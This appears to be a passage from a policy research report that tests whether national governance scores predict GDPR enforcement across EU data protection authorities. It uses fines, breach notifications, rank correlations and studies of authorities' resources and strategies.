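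These four cases would count as successes in a table of fines, because the authorities detected the conduct, investigated it and reached decisions. Clearview never appealed, so no court will remove the fines from the total. But Clearview has not paid and, as far as noyb can tell, has not complied either. The same authorities might easily collect a fine from a firm with an office and a bank account in their own country. The failure therefore shows the limits of their power abroad and is poor evidence of how well they enforce rules at home.

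Clearview did fight its British fine (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The Information Commissioner fined the company more than £7.5 million in May 2022. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, and in October 2025 a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling. The Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026. One issue was whether the law covers a foreign company whose clients are foreign governments. A researcher could have recorded the same fine as a success in 2022, a failure in 2023 and a partial success in 2025.

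Noyb has responded by filing a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The Dutch authority has said it would investigate whether the directors are personally liable. Managers may find a criminal case harder to ignore than a fine on a company with no European assets, but it is too early to know whether either approach will work.

Collection is also slow when the company is within reach. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that firms have paid barely €20 million, or 0.4%, of the about €4.5 billion in fines that Ireland's authority has imposed. A court must confirm an Irish fine before it becomes payable, and firms can challenge the fine before then. Google challenged one in November 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

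Ireland may eventually collect most of its money, so the 0.4% collected so far partly reflects how recent and how large the fines are. A better measure would take all the fines from one year and check, for example, five years later how much had survived in court and how much the firms had paid. An authority would then not look better than another just because its fines were older and already settled.

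### Inspections and breach notifications

Inspections show whether an authority looks for violations before anyone complains. Ngando Black, of the Institute for Data & AI Practices, studied annual reports from fifteen data protection authorities around the world, but found comparable inspection figures for only five countries. He divided each country's inspections in 2023 by an estimate of the number of organisations subject to the law:

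| Country | Inspections in 2023 | Estimated organisations | Yearly rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| France | 300–400 | 3.5 million | 0.010% |
| Spain | 250–350 | 2.8 million | 0.011% |
| United Kingdom | 500–600 | 4.2 million | 0.012% |
| Canada | 150–200 | 1.2 million | 0.013% |
| Germany | 800–1,000 | 5.8 million | 0.015% |

The inspection rates are all around one in 10,000 a year, so an organisation can expect an inspection once every 10,000 years. Ngando Black mistakenly concludes that it can expect one every 100 years, but its chance of an inspection in that time is only about 1%.

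The comparison supports the claim that inspections are rare, but it is too rough to rank the five countries. Authorities define an inspection differently, the number of organisations is estimated from business registers, and the rates are so close that a modest error in the estimates could reverse their order. The German figures are especially doubtful because the article calls the German authority the DSB, which is the Austrian authority's abbreviation, and lists the German authority among those whose data were not detailed enough for the table. The article also promotes software for supervising firms on a large scale, so its author has a reason to stress how little inspectors can cover.

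The average is also a poor guide to any particular firm's risk, because authorities don't choose whom to inspect at random. A hospital group or a social media platform probably faces a much higher risk than a bakery that keeps a customer list. For AI rules, the most useful rate would cover only the firms that make or use the regulated systems, but a new authority may not know which firms those are.

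Breach notifications come from the firms themselves. The GDPR often requires an organisation that loses control of personal data to tell the authority, normally within 72 hours. A high number can mean that firms comply with this duty, that attacks are frequent or that security is poor. Over the year to January 2026, Dutch organisations reported about 224 breaches per 100,000 people and Romanian ones about 1.4, according to DLA Piper. Dutch organisations are unlikely to suffer 160 times as many breaches per person, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in reporting. Notifications may therefore indicate compliance with this one duty, but they provide little evidence of what the authority does next.

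Counts of reported data breaches are also hard to compare over time. For several countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, DLA Piper had data for only part of the period and had to extrapolate the rest. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting the reporting duty to breaches that pose a high risk to people. This would reduce the counts even if firms and authorities behaved as before.

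### Checking obedience from outside

Researchers can measure enforcement without official records by testing whether firms comply. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) reviewed empirical research on EU data protection law from 1995 to March 2022 in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*. They criticise official evaluations for relying on partial statistics and on surveys of perceptions, and argue that policymakers have neglected evidence scattered across academic fields. The studies they cite include one that automatically collected consent pop-ups from websites and another that examined whether Android apps ask permission before third parties track their users. Other researchers count the trackers on websites.

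This method makes low fine counts less ambiguous because it estimates $v$, the share of firms that break the rule. Suppose researchers test a random sample of websites in two countries and find unlawful pop-ups on 40% of them in the first and 10% in the second. If both countries have the same number of websites and issue the same number of fines for unlawful pop-ups, a website that breaks the rule is four times as likely to be fined in the second country. Researchers need both the test results and the fine counts to make this comparison.

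Outside tests cannot detect every violation. A researcher can see whether a website offers a "reject" button, but not whether the company deletes data when it should. Someone could test hiring software for bias by sending it matched job applications, but would need the authority's powers to read its training records. Good results may also have little to do with the national authority. A firm might use one compliant pop-up throughout Europe because it fears the French regulator, and a test would then record good compliance in every country where its website operates.

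### Matching the outcome to the question

A measure of how active an authority is should count all its final decisions, including orders and reprimands, and adjust for the number of firms it supervises. Counting only fines would underrate authorities that get results in other ways. How long an authority's cross-border cases take and whether other authorities have to push it to act are better indicators of whether it can handle a large technology company. That comparison should include only authorities that lead such cases.

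A company estimating its own risk needs inspection and decision rates for firms of its size and in its industry. Citizens care more about whether firms obey, and measuring that requires testing firms from outside. Breach notifications are mainly useful to people studying the duty to report breaches.

The outcome closest to state capacity is the share of violations that an authority either gets firms to correct or punishes with a fine that is paid and survives any court challenge. No country publishes that figure. A researcher could approximate it by combining outside tests with a record of what happened to each decision, but court cases take so long that the result would describe the authority as it was several years earlier. Quicker studies must use completed decisions or fines, and a weak correlation between governance scores and either measure would not prove that the scores are useless.

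Researchers should choose their measure of enforcement before they see the results. Someone who compares two governance scores with six measures of enforcement gets twelve correlations. If the scores had no predictive value and the twelve tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one correlation was significant at the 5% level. The measures overlap, so the true chance is probably lower, but it is still high enough that a single significant correlation is weak evidence that the scores predict enforcement.

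## Do the scores predict GDPR enforcement in Europe?

The GDPR offers the cleanest available test of governance scores, because about thirty countries enforce the same law and publish some record of their enforcement. The scores predict fines poorly. In 2025, countries with higher government effectiveness scores tended to issue fewer fines per person, and the value of the fines was almost unrelated to the score. The scores are much more closely related to the number of data breaches that organisations report, but those reports mostly reflect what firms do rather than enforcement.

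### What researchers have tested so far

No published study appears to have regressed GDPR enforcement on the WGI or a state capacity index. The closest studies instead use the country's identity, the size of the company or the date of the first enforcement action.

In *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance* (2020), Ruohonen and Hjerppe expected fines to reflect the large differences in staff and resources among data protection authorities, which are close to differences in state capacity. They took 294 cases from a law firm's online collection in September 2020, translated the decisions into English by machine and tested which features predicted the size of the fine. The country helped predict it, but the wording of the decision predicted it better than the country and other basic facts about the case.

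This result shows that countries differ but not why. A regression that gives every country its own coefficient looks like this:

$$\log F_i = a_c + \gamma X_i + u_i$$

Here $F_i$ is the size of fine $i$, $X_i$ describes the case, $u_i$ is the error and $a_c$ is the level of fines in country $c$. The term $a_c$ absorbs all differences between countries, including their courts, companies and habits as well as their capacity. To test a governance score $S_c$, a researcher would have to replace $a_c$ with $a + \beta S_c$ and check whether $\beta$ is positive. The model cannot include both $a_c$ and $\beta S_c$, because each country has only one score over a short period.

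Even that version would leave out authorities that never fine anyone, because all 294 cases ended in a fine. Spain supplied many of the cases, and German cases are probably underrepresented.

Mike (2022), in *Data Protection has Entered the Chat*, built regression models of fines in Romania from companies' business figures. This may help show which companies get larger fines, but it cannot test a governance score because every company in the data faces the same government.

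*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), a study of website visits, comes closer to comparing countries. It groups websites by whether the country where their main EU audience lives began enforcement by the end of 2018 or later. It lists institutional capacity as one possible reason for an early start, along with complaints and how well firms already complied, but measures none of them.

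Fines have received the most empirical attention, according to the review by Li and colleagues. Some of the studies it covers compare the fines different countries impose for the same kind of violation, which is a better design than comparing national totals because it holds the offence roughly constant. Fewer studies compare how authorities enforce, and *Varieties of enforcement strategies post-GDPR*, which surveyed 18 authorities, calls the literature scarce.

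### A test on 21 countries

The simple calculation below, done for this report, uses published figures for the 21 EU member states from Austria to Poland in alphabetical order. It compares each country's government effectiveness with its GDPR record in the following year.

The scores come from HistorySaid's *European Union*, an unofficial copy of World Bank data. HistorySaid labels them 2025, but the World Bank's series ends in 2024 and HistorySaid's *Germany Government Effectiveness 2020s* skips 2024, so they are probably the 2024 scores. The fines come from *Clarity in action*, the European Data Protection Board's annual report for 2025. The breach notifications come from DLA Piper and cover the year to January 2026. The populations are calculated from DLA Piper's totals and rates, except for Czechia, where the two do not match and 10.84 million is used instead.

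| Country | Government effectiveness | Fines in 2025 | Fines per million people | Value of fines, € per 1,000 people | Breach notifications per 100,000 people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Denmark | 2.11 | 2 | 0.335 | 2 | 167.12 |
| Luxembourg | 1.94 | 7 | 10.43 | 322 | 70.04 |
| Ireland | 1.77 | 4 | 0.76 | 101,428 | 112.86 |
| Finland | 1.61 | 3 | 0.53 | 669 | 132.46 |
| Netherlands | 1.50 | 4 | 0.23 | 68 | 223.79 |
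| Estonia | 1.39 | 5 | 4.19 | 2,590 | 18.12 |
| Austria | 1.29 | 58 | 6.47 | 16 | 18.90 |
| Czechia | 1.25 | 5 | 0.46 | 13 | 3.54 |
| Belgium | 1.11 | 4 | 0.334 | 6 | 10.17 |
| Germany | 1.06 | 499 | 5.93 | 572 | 40.97 |
| France | 1.05 | 84 | 1.23 | 7,119 | 13.65 |
| Lithuania | 1.04 | 5 | 1.90 | 10 | 11.33 |
| Croatia | 0.81 | 13 | 3.14 | 1,624 | 2.27 |
| Italy | 0.60 | 190 | 3.11 | 245 | 4.04 |
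| Cyprus | 0.57 | 13 | 9.82 | 70 | 5.59 |
| Latvia | 0.47 | 5 | 2.78 | 181 | 8.61 |
| Hungary | 0.43 | 65 | 6.60 | 26 | 6.88 |
| Malta | 0.36 | 2 | 4.26 | 48 | 23.03 |
| Poland | 0.26 | 32 | 0.83 | 396 | 49.27 |
| Greece | 0.23 | 24 | 2.29 | 151 | 2.75 |
| Bulgaria | −0.21 | 81 | 11.94 | 115 | 5.63 |

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same countries. Rank the countries from 1 to 21 on the score and again on the outcome, take the difference $d$ between each country's two ranks, and put the squared differences into this formula:

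$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Denmark, for example, is 1st on the score and 19th on fines per million people, so $d$ is 18 and $d^2$ is 324. The squares for all 21 countries add up to 2,144, and $n(n^2-1)$ is 9,240, so the correlation is $1 - 12{,}864/9{,}240$, or −0.39. The other two columns work the same way:

| Outcome | Sum of squared differences | Rank correlation with the score |
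|---|---:|---:|
| Fines per million people | 2,144 | −0.39 |
| Value of fines per person | 1,460 | 0.05 |
| Breach notifications per 100,000 people | 580 | 0.62 |

With 21 countries, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level if it is above about 0.435 or below about −0.435. Only the correlation for notifications is strong enough. It would still be significant after correcting for the three tests, since chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about three times in a thousand.

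This test is so small that it would have less than an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. The 95% interval for the correlation between the scores and the value of fines runs from about −0.39 to 0.47, so a moderate link in either direction is possible. For the number of fines, the interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.05, so a strong positive link is very unlikely.

Leaving out six countries could matter, because four of them (Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain and Romania) issue many fines. If the six rank roughly where they usually have in the EU, with Sweden near the top, Slovenia, Portugal and Spain in the middle, and Slovakia and Romania near the bottom, the correlations for all 27 countries would be about −0.39 for fines and 0.66 for notifications. The threshold for significance with 27 countries is about 0.38, so the negative correlation with fines would just reach it.

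Small countries also make the results less reliable. Malta ranks 7th for fines per million people with only two fines. Among the twelve most populous of the 21 countries, the correlation is −0.59 for fines and 0.55 for notifications, and the threshold is 0.59. The signs are the same as for all 21 countries, but twelve countries are too few to conclude much more. Errors in the scores matter less here. Germany, France and Lithuania score within 0.02 of one another, and swapping Germany with Lithuania would change the correlation with fines by only about 0.02.

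### Many small fines and a few huge ones

Slovakia issued 542 fines in 2025, 25% of all those the EDPB counted in 30 countries. They came to about €469,000, or €865 each, which was 0.04% of the total value. Ireland issued only four fines (0.2%), but they were worth about €531 million, or 46% of the total value. Ranking countries by number of fines measures a different activity from ranking them by value, so it would be odd if one score predicted both. *Skadden's GDPR Risk Compass* (Kerr-Shaw, Simon and colleagues, 2026), written by lawyers who advise companies, treats the two separately, sorting regulators into four groups by the number and size of their fines.

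The negative correlation comes partly from Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia, which issue many small fines. In 2025 they issued 870 fines, which made up 40% of the total number but 0.2% of the total value. The average fine in each country was below €10,000. Daigle and Khan (2022), in *The Changing Tides of Data Protection Regulation and Enforcement in Europe*, describe a similar pattern from their earlier work on the first two years of the GDPR. Western authorities imposed larger fines, often on American technology companies, while eastern ones imposed smaller fines, mainly on domestic firms.

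Fining habits from before the GDPR may explain some of this. According to Mike, the maximum fine then was about €11,000 in Romania and €12,510 in Slovenia, but €600,000 in Spain. In 2025 the average fine was about €4,300 in Romania, €2,100 in Slovenia and €140,000 in Spain. Three countries are too few to establish a rule, but a governance score would not measure such habits.

An authority can issue an €865 fine after a short investigation and with little risk of a long court case, whereas a large fine on a company with good lawyers may take years to prepare and defend. A weaker government that issues more fines therefore isn't necessarily enforcing the GDPR better.

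The scores fit the countries at the other end of the table just as poorly. Denmark has the highest score of the 21 but issued only two fines, worth €13,300, although its low total partly reflects the role of its courts. Sweden, which also has a reputation for good administration, issued three, worth €23,350. The Swedish figure comes from a quiet year, and DLA Piper puts the country's fines since 2018 at about €28 million. Denmark's total over the same period is under €1 million. Low counts may also reflect good compliance.

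An authority's past fines seem to predict its enforcement better than the scores do. In 2021, *3 Years Later*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, listed Spain, Italy, Romania, Hungary and Germany as the countries with the most fines so far. In 2025, Germany, Spain, Italy and Romania were among the top five in the EU, and Hungary was ninth. Some of this persistence is because large countries issue more fines, but size doesn't explain Romania and Hungary, which issued far more than the Netherlands in 2025.

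The EDPB's annual report gives total fines for 2025 as €1.146 billion in the text but €1.161 billion in the table. The countries in the table add up to the higher figure. The gap of €15.2 million is close to Poland's total of €15.3 million, so the text may come from a draft that left Poland out. None of the correlations above depends on the total.

### How headquarters decide the totals

Most of the money from GDPR fines comes from cross-border cases, which the one-stop-shop rule assigns to the country where the company has its main EU establishment. If a user in Vienna complains about an app whose maker has its main establishment in Dublin, the Irish authority leads the case and any fine counts toward Ireland's total, even if most of the people affected live elsewhere.

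The size of a fine also depends on the company's revenue. Daigle and Khan write that an authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, depending on the violation. For a company with revenue of €100 billion, 4% is €4 billion, wherever its European office is. A country that hosts a few such companies can therefore collect more from one decision than another country does from hundreds.

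A few decisions account for most of the fines, by value, in Ireland and Luxembourg. Ireland's authority imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines, and those eight make up about 87% of its total since 2018. Almost all of Luxembourg's total comes from its fine on Amazon.

The timing of these fines is hard to explain with a score that changes slowly. Privacy advocates used to regard Ireland and Luxembourg as friendlier to companies than their neighbours, according to Daigle and Khan. The ICCL's *2021 DPA report* (2021), by an Irish civil liberties group, found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Luxembourg then fined Amazon in July 2021, and that fine made up about 57% of the value of all GDPR fines by the end of the year. Ireland fined WhatsApp €225 million in September. Within three months, two countries with a reputation for leniency had become the leaders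 in fines, though the general quality of their governments had not changed enough to explain it.

One year of fines could hide a longer-term link, so a second test uses DLA Piper's totals since 2018. The correlation between government effectiveness and the total value of fines per person is 0.24, higher than the 0.05 for 2025 but still well below the threshold. Almost all of this correlation comes from Ireland and Luxembourg, which host large technology companies, and it falls to 0.02 without them.

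The same test shows that a single fine can change such figures considerably. The EDPB's table seems to include the disputed Estonian fine that DLA Piper leaves out. Adding it to the totals since 2018 raises the correlation for the 21 countries from 0.24 to 0.34.

Good government might still influence fines by attracting companies. A firm choosing a European base may care about reliable courts and predictable officials, which government effectiveness and regulatory quality partly measure. Countries with better scores could then attract more headquarters and eventually impose larger fines, even if their authorities were no stricter or more skilled. Companies may also have preferred countries where they expected a lenient regulator, in which case expected weakness would have led to larger total fines. A correlation between scores and fines could not distinguish between these explanations.

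Researchers could remove the effect of location by spreading each cross-border fine over the people it protects. If they divided Ireland's €530 million fine against TikTok among about 450 million EU residents, Ireland's share would be about €6 million and Germany's about €99 million. That would measure how much protection residents get, but it would credit the German authority for work it did not do. Alternatively, researchers could compare only domestic cases, which every authority has, but neither the EDPB's table nor DLA Piper's separates these from cross-border cases.

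Ireland's large cases should still count as evidence of its ability to enforce the GDPR. Its authority had to investigate global companies, satisfy its counterparts in other countries and write long decisions, even if other authorities sometimes had to push it. But we can't infer from Ireland's total how a Finnish or Czech authority would have handled the same cases. The EDPB counted 572 final decisions under the one-stop-shop in 2025. A study of how long each lead authority took over its share of them, and whether courts upheld them, would tell us more than the value of the fines.

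The EDPB also says it did not have to issue any binding decisions in 2025, which it takes as a sign of growing consensus between authorities. That is plausible, but a low number of contentious cases could also explain it.

### Why breach notifications fit better

Notification rates match the scores well at the top of the table. The five countries with the highest scores (Denmark, Luxembourg, Ireland, Finland and the Netherlands) also have the five highest notification rates among the 21. Greece is 20th on both lists. A likely reason is that notifications depend on thousands of organisations knowing the rule, keeping adequate records and trusting the authority enough to report their own mistakes. These habits are probably more common in well-run states. Also, no single headquarters or court case can dominate the count.

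Poland and Czechia are large exceptions. Poland has the third-lowest score but the sixth-highest rate, and Czechia has a score of 1.25 but fewer notifications per person than Bulgaria. If the two had swapped rates, the correlation would have been about 0.81. These neighbours have had the same duty to report since 2018, so the difference probably comes from how their authorities have explained and applied it, or from how they count notifications.

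Notification counts can also change much faster than a government's capacity does. In DLA Piper's figures, Bulgaria's notifications rose from 38 to 382 in a year and Romania's from 61 to 249, while Slovakia's fell from 200 to 121. DLA Piper notes that some countries have changed how they record notifications.

Income might explain the whole pattern. Richer countries have more digital services, more large employers and more people whose job is to handle personal data, all of which should lead to more notifications. Suppose government effectiveness correlated with income at 0.79 among these countries, as Hanson and Sigman's index does worldwide, and income correlated with notifications at 0.6. Controlling for income would then cut the correlation between the score and notifications from 0.62 to about 0.30, which would no longer be significant. The 0.6 is an assumption, though a modest one.

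Even if the link held up under that check, it would be about how firms report, not how the regulator responds. It would be most useful to someone designing a rule that relies on firms to report their own failures, because a good score may mean that more firms will report.

### The effect of comparing similar countries

Europe may be too uniform to test the scores fairly. Scores that separate strong states from weak ones may still fail to rank countries with similar capacity. Of the 21 countries, only Bulgaria scores below zero. By comparison, the 2024 averages that the OPEC Fund, a development lender, gives for developing regions range from 0.45 in emerging Asia to −0.76 in sub-Saharan Africa. The narrow range of scores within Europe must therefore have some effect on the European results.

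Statisticians have a standard correction for it. Suppose the outcome rises with the score along a straight line, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line everywhere. The ratio $r^2/(1-r^2)$ then compares the variation that the score explains with the variation it does not. If the scores in a wider group have a standard deviation $k$ times as large, the explained part grows by $k^2$ while the rest stays the same. Solving for the correlation $R$ in the wider group gives:

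$$R = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

The standard deviation of government effectiveness is about 0.62 among the 21 countries and about 1 worldwide, so $k$ is about 1.6. A correlation of 0.30 within Europe would correspond to:

$$R = \frac{0.30 \times 1.6}{\sqrt{1 - 0.09 + 0.09 \times 2.56}} \approx 0.45$$

An increase that large could turn a weak correlation into a respectable one, but the correction never changes the sign. It raises the correlation for the value of fines only from 0.05 to 0.08, and it strengthens the negative correlation for the number of fines to about −0.56. These figures are rough because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations, not ranks. Still, if the correlation within Europe is zero or negative, the narrow range of scores there cannot be hiding a strong positive relationship.

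The formula's assumptions are also doubtful here. It is valid only if European countries differ from others solely because they have higher scores, but they also share a law, a court and a board that can overrule their authorities. A poor country outside Europe may have no data protection authority, so its fines would be zero whatever its score, and the relationship would no longer be a straight line. The corrected figure is best read as a guess at what the relationship would be if every country had adopted the GDPR.

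For a company choosing between Denmark and Poland, the uncorrected correlation is the relevant one because both countries are in Europe. The corrected correlation would matter more for comparing Denmark with Mali, but people probably don't need an index to guess which of those two is more likely to enforce a data protection law.

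## What explains the differences between data protection authorities?

Data protection authorities enforce the same law differently partly because some lack staff and money, and partly because they make different choices about how to use their powers. National governance scores don't predict either resources or choices well. The Netherlands scores much higher than Italy on government effectiveness, but in 2025 its authority issued four fines and Italy's issued 190. Gingerich found in Latin America that agencies under one government can differ greatly, so explaining such gaps requires studying the individual authorities.

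### What authorities plan and what they do

The most detailed comparison is Ido Sivan-Sevilla's *Varieties of enforcement strategies post-GDPR*, a 2024 journal article. The figures below come from the conference version, *Data Protection Gatekeepers post-GDPR*, which has the same sample, method and main conclusions.

Sivan-Sevilla surveyed 17 national authorities and Hamburg's. Four yes-or-no questions measured how widely an authority supervises: whether it accepts complaints from anyone, handles every complaint, starts its own investigations, and extends an investigation beyond the original complaint. Four more measured coercion: whether it fines firms without giving them a second chance, fines them without a warning, refused to be lenient with them when the GDPR was new, and names them publicly. Each yes earned a point and each "sometimes" half a point, so both scales run from 0 to 4.

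Sivan-Sevilla also collected data on what 15 of the 18 authorities did in 2019 and 2020. The data cover investigations as a share of complaints, and fines as a share of all enforcement actions, which also include warnings, reprimands, orders and bans. Many authorities planned to be stricter than they were. Ten of the 18 scored at or above the midpoint on both scales, but eight of the 15 investigated fewer than a third of their complaints, and 11 used fines in less than half of their enforcement actions.

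To explain the differences, Sivan-Sevilla used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to occur with an outcome. Researchers often use it when they have too few cases for a regression. Each authority gets a membership score between 0 and 1 for each condition. For the condition of having many technical experts, an authority with two scores close to 0, one with six scores 0.5, and one with twelve scores close to 1. The other conditions were whether the authority said it had enough resources, how often national newspapers mentioned data protection, and whether the authority's budget depended on the fines it collected.

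An authority's membership in a combination is its lowest membership in any part of it. The method then checks how reliably the outcome accompanies the combination:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum_i \min(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is authority $i$'s membership in the combination and $y_i$ is its membership in the outcome. Suppose one authority has memberships of 0.8 in the combination and 0.9 in the outcome, and another has 0.6 and 0.3. Adding the smaller of each authority's two numbers gives 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. Dividing that by the sum of the $x_i$, 1.4, gives 0.79, just below the 0.8 that Sivan-Sevilla required. Dividing by the sum of the $y_i$ instead tests whether the condition is necessary for the outcome, and the threshold for that test was 0.9.

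No condition was necessary for any outcome, and no combination of conditions explained coercion. Two combinations were associated with plans for wide supervision. The authorities in France, Poland and the United Kingdom had many technical experts and said they had enough resources. Those in Belgium, Czechia, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovakia had few experts and said they lacked resources.

The result for wide supervision is weaker than it looks. Twelve of the 18 authorities scored at least 3 out of 4 on it, so many groupings of authorities would have passed the test. One of the four questions also partly measures a legal duty, because the GDPR requires authorities to handle complaints.

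The gap between plans and actions is more informative. The table shows the nine authorities in Sivan-Sevilla's main groups, with the government effectiveness scores from the earlier table where it includes the country:

| Authority | Government effectiveness | Technical experts | Says it has enough resources | Planned supervision (0–4) | Planned coercion (0–4) | Investigations per 100 complaints | Fines as share of actions |
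|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Netherlands | 1.50 | 4 | No | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 24% |
| Czechia | 1.25 | 4 | No | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 83% |
| Belgium | 1.11 | 5 | No | 3 | 3 | 18 | 46% |
| France | 1.05 | 25 | Yes | 4 | 2 | 50 | 16% |
| Poland | 0.26 | 11 | Yes | 3 | 1 | 29 | 4% |
| Bulgaria | −0.21 | 7 | No | 1 | 1.5 | 74 | 77% |
| Romania | – | 1 | No | 3 | 3 | 7.6 | 9% |
| Slovakia | – | 2 | No | 3 | 3 | 61 | 47% |
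| United Kingdom | – | 22 | Yes | 3 | 1 | – | – |

Sivan-Sevilla concludes that the five authorities without enough staff and money could not carry out their plans. This explanation best fits Romania and the Netherlands, which investigated very few complaints and had the fewest employees per complaint of the 15 authorities. It doesn't fit Slovakia, which investigated 61% of its complaints. The text of the conference paper includes Slovakia among the authorities that failed to act, but the paper's table of results leaves it out.

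Czechia investigated few complaints, as one would expect from a shortage of staff, but it used fines far more than it had planned. Sivan-Sevilla's measure adds up the differences between plans and actions in both directions. Recalculating it from the published data suggests that more than half of the Czech gap comes from those extra fines. The numbers are small, since the 83% of Czech actions that were fines amounts to about 19 out of 23. By the same calculation, Estonia had a gap about as large as Belgium's, although it said it had enough resources.

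These groups do not match the national scores. The Dutch authority said it lacked resources, although the Netherlands has the highest score in the table, while Poland's authority said it had enough despite one of the lowest national scores. The scores for Belgium, Czechia and France are too close together to rank reliably, and all the scores are from several years after the survey.

Ten national authorities appear in both the earlier table of scores and the data on actions. Among them, the rank correlation between government effectiveness and investigations per complaint is −0.83, which is significant even in such a small sample. It weakens to about −0.6 when Sweden, Slovenia, Slovakia and Romania are added at roughly their usual ranks. The Dutch authority received roughly nine times as many complaints per person each year as the Bulgarian one, which alone would make its investigation rate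 much lower, so the correlation doesn't mean that good government makes regulators passive.

### When fines fund the authority

Bulgaria planned narrow supervision and fairly mild sanctions, but it investigated and fined at some of the highest rates in the study. Sivan-Sevilla suggests this may be because the Bulgarian authority's budget depended on the fines it collected.

The conference paper calls Bulgaria unique in this respect, but its own data list the same link for Hamburg and Slovakia. This strengthens the argument, because the three authorities rank second, third and fourth of 15 for investigations per complaint. If the link had no effect, the chance of all three ranking in the top four would be less than 1%. All three also rank in the top five for use of fines.

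Bulgaria's 77% is probably too high. It implies that the authority took about 175 enforcement actions in two years, 135 of them fines. But the EDPB (2023), in its contribution to the European Commission's GDPR review, reports that Bulgaria used its corrective powers in 208 decisions in 2020 alone. If that count is right, fines made up at most 65% of its decisions, which would still be well above the share for the typical authority in the study.

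Three cases cannot show that the budget link caused the fines. A government that wants strict enforcement might also let its regulator keep the money, and Romania issues many small fines without such a link. The incentive could also lead authorities to pursue the wrong cases, because one that needs revenue may prefer a hundred quick fines against small firms to one long investigation of an AI company.

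### Staff, money and technical skill

In 2020, the browser company Brave's *New data on GDPR enforcement agencies reveal why the GDPR is failing* reported that only six of 28 national enforcers had more than ten technology specialists. Half had budgets below €5 million, and almost a third of the EU's specialists worked for German authorities. Brave sells privacy as a feature of its browser and was filing a complaint against 27 governments at the time, so it had reasons to stress the shortage. But its count for the United Kingdom is close to Sivan-Sevilla's, since 3% of 680 employees is about 20 people, compared with 22 in the survey.

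Budgets have grown since then. The EDPB found that between 2020 and 2024 they rose in 27 of the 28 countries with full figures, by as much as 130% in Cyprus, and fell by 15% in Greece. Most authorities still said they lacked resources, and 57% said they were not properly equipped for cross-border cooperation. Authorities have an interest in saying so, since governments set their budgets.

A shortage can leave an authority less time for its own investigations. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency carried out 70 interviews at authorities in all 27 member states for *GDPR in practice* (2024). Many interviewees said complaints take up time they would otherwise spend on their own investigations, because the law obliges them to handle even trivial ones. This matters for AI because a person whose job application was rejected by biased software may never suspect it, and so may never complain.

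The workload is still growing. MLex's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* reports that 2025 was a record year for complaints at many authorities.

More money doesn't quickly solve the shortage of skills either. Several people told FRA they struggled to compete with private employers for technical and legal experts. Some had to recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists, and then train them on the job. The EDPB tries to fill some of these gaps with shared experts and tools, which a national score does not include. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it published work on assessing algorithms for bias and trained 50 people from 24 countries in auditing AI.

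Even among authorities with many employees, output varies enormously. The EDPB data cover decisions that used any corrective power, including reprimands and orders as well as fines. For ten of the larger authorities, the figures for 2022 can be compared with staff numbers, expressed as full-time posts:

| Country | Staff | Corrective decisions | Decisions per employee |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spain | 218 | 774 | 3.55 |
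| Bulgaria | 75 | 258 | 3.44 |
| Germany | 1,046 | 3,261 | 3.12 |
| Italy | 148 | 222 | 1.50 |
| Hungary | 123 | 170 | 1.38 |
| France | 270 | 178 | 0.66 |
| Sweden | 105 | 67 | 0.64 |
| Poland | 259 | 36 | 0.14 |
| Netherlands | 174 | 17 | 0.10 |
| Czechia | 107 | 8 | 0.07 |

Spain made about 36 times as many decisions per employee as the Netherlands. Some of this gap must come from differences in the kinds of cases the two authorities handle and how they count them. Czechia also had an unusual year in 2021, when it made 58 such decisions. But a lack of staff alone can't easily explain differences this large.

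These data also allow a fairer test of the national scores than fines alone. The rank correlation between government effectiveness and corrective decisions per person in 2022 is −0.02 across the 17 countries with both figures. Leaving out other sanctions therefore does not by itself explain the weak results for fines.

### Authorities that can act but choose not to

Noyb argues that the main problem is authorities' willingness to enforce. Max Schrems says they already have all the means they need. Noyb's best example is the Netherlands, where the authority's budget grew by 62% between 2020 and 2024 without a significant rise in fines. In 2023 it had almost €37 million to spend and imposed €1.98 million in fines.

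The example shows that money doesn't automatically produce fines, but it doesn't prove that the authority is unwilling to impose them. The authority may have spent the money on complaints, advice or other duties, and the EDPB (2022) warns that budgets are hard to compare because authorities have different responsibilities. Large cases also take years. Noyb's figures on fines end in 2023, so they exclude the €290 million fine that the Dutch authority imposed on Uber in August 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States. Given that fine and a total of only €1.2 million in 2025, the authority looks selective rather than inactive.

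The United Kingdom is a clearer case of restraint. Its Information Commissioner told the EDPB in 2019 that it had enough resources, and it had more technical experts than any other authority in Sivan-Sevilla's survey except France's. It scored 3 out of 4 for planned supervision but only 1 for planned coercion, which it earned by naming firms. Its strategy therefore included a preference for mild sanctions before the recent criticism.

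Since 2022 the Commissioner has generally reprimanded public bodies instead of fining them, arguing publicly that a fine takes money from the people who use the service. But in October 2025 it fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million over a data breach, so it can complete a big case when it chooses to.

The open letter of November 2025 came after the Commissioner decided not to formally investigate the Ministry of Defence, which had leaked the details of thousands of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The signatories complained of a collapse in enforcement. They had a good argument that reprimands alone give a careless ministry little reason to change, but their letter doesn't show that the Commissioner was unable to investigate.

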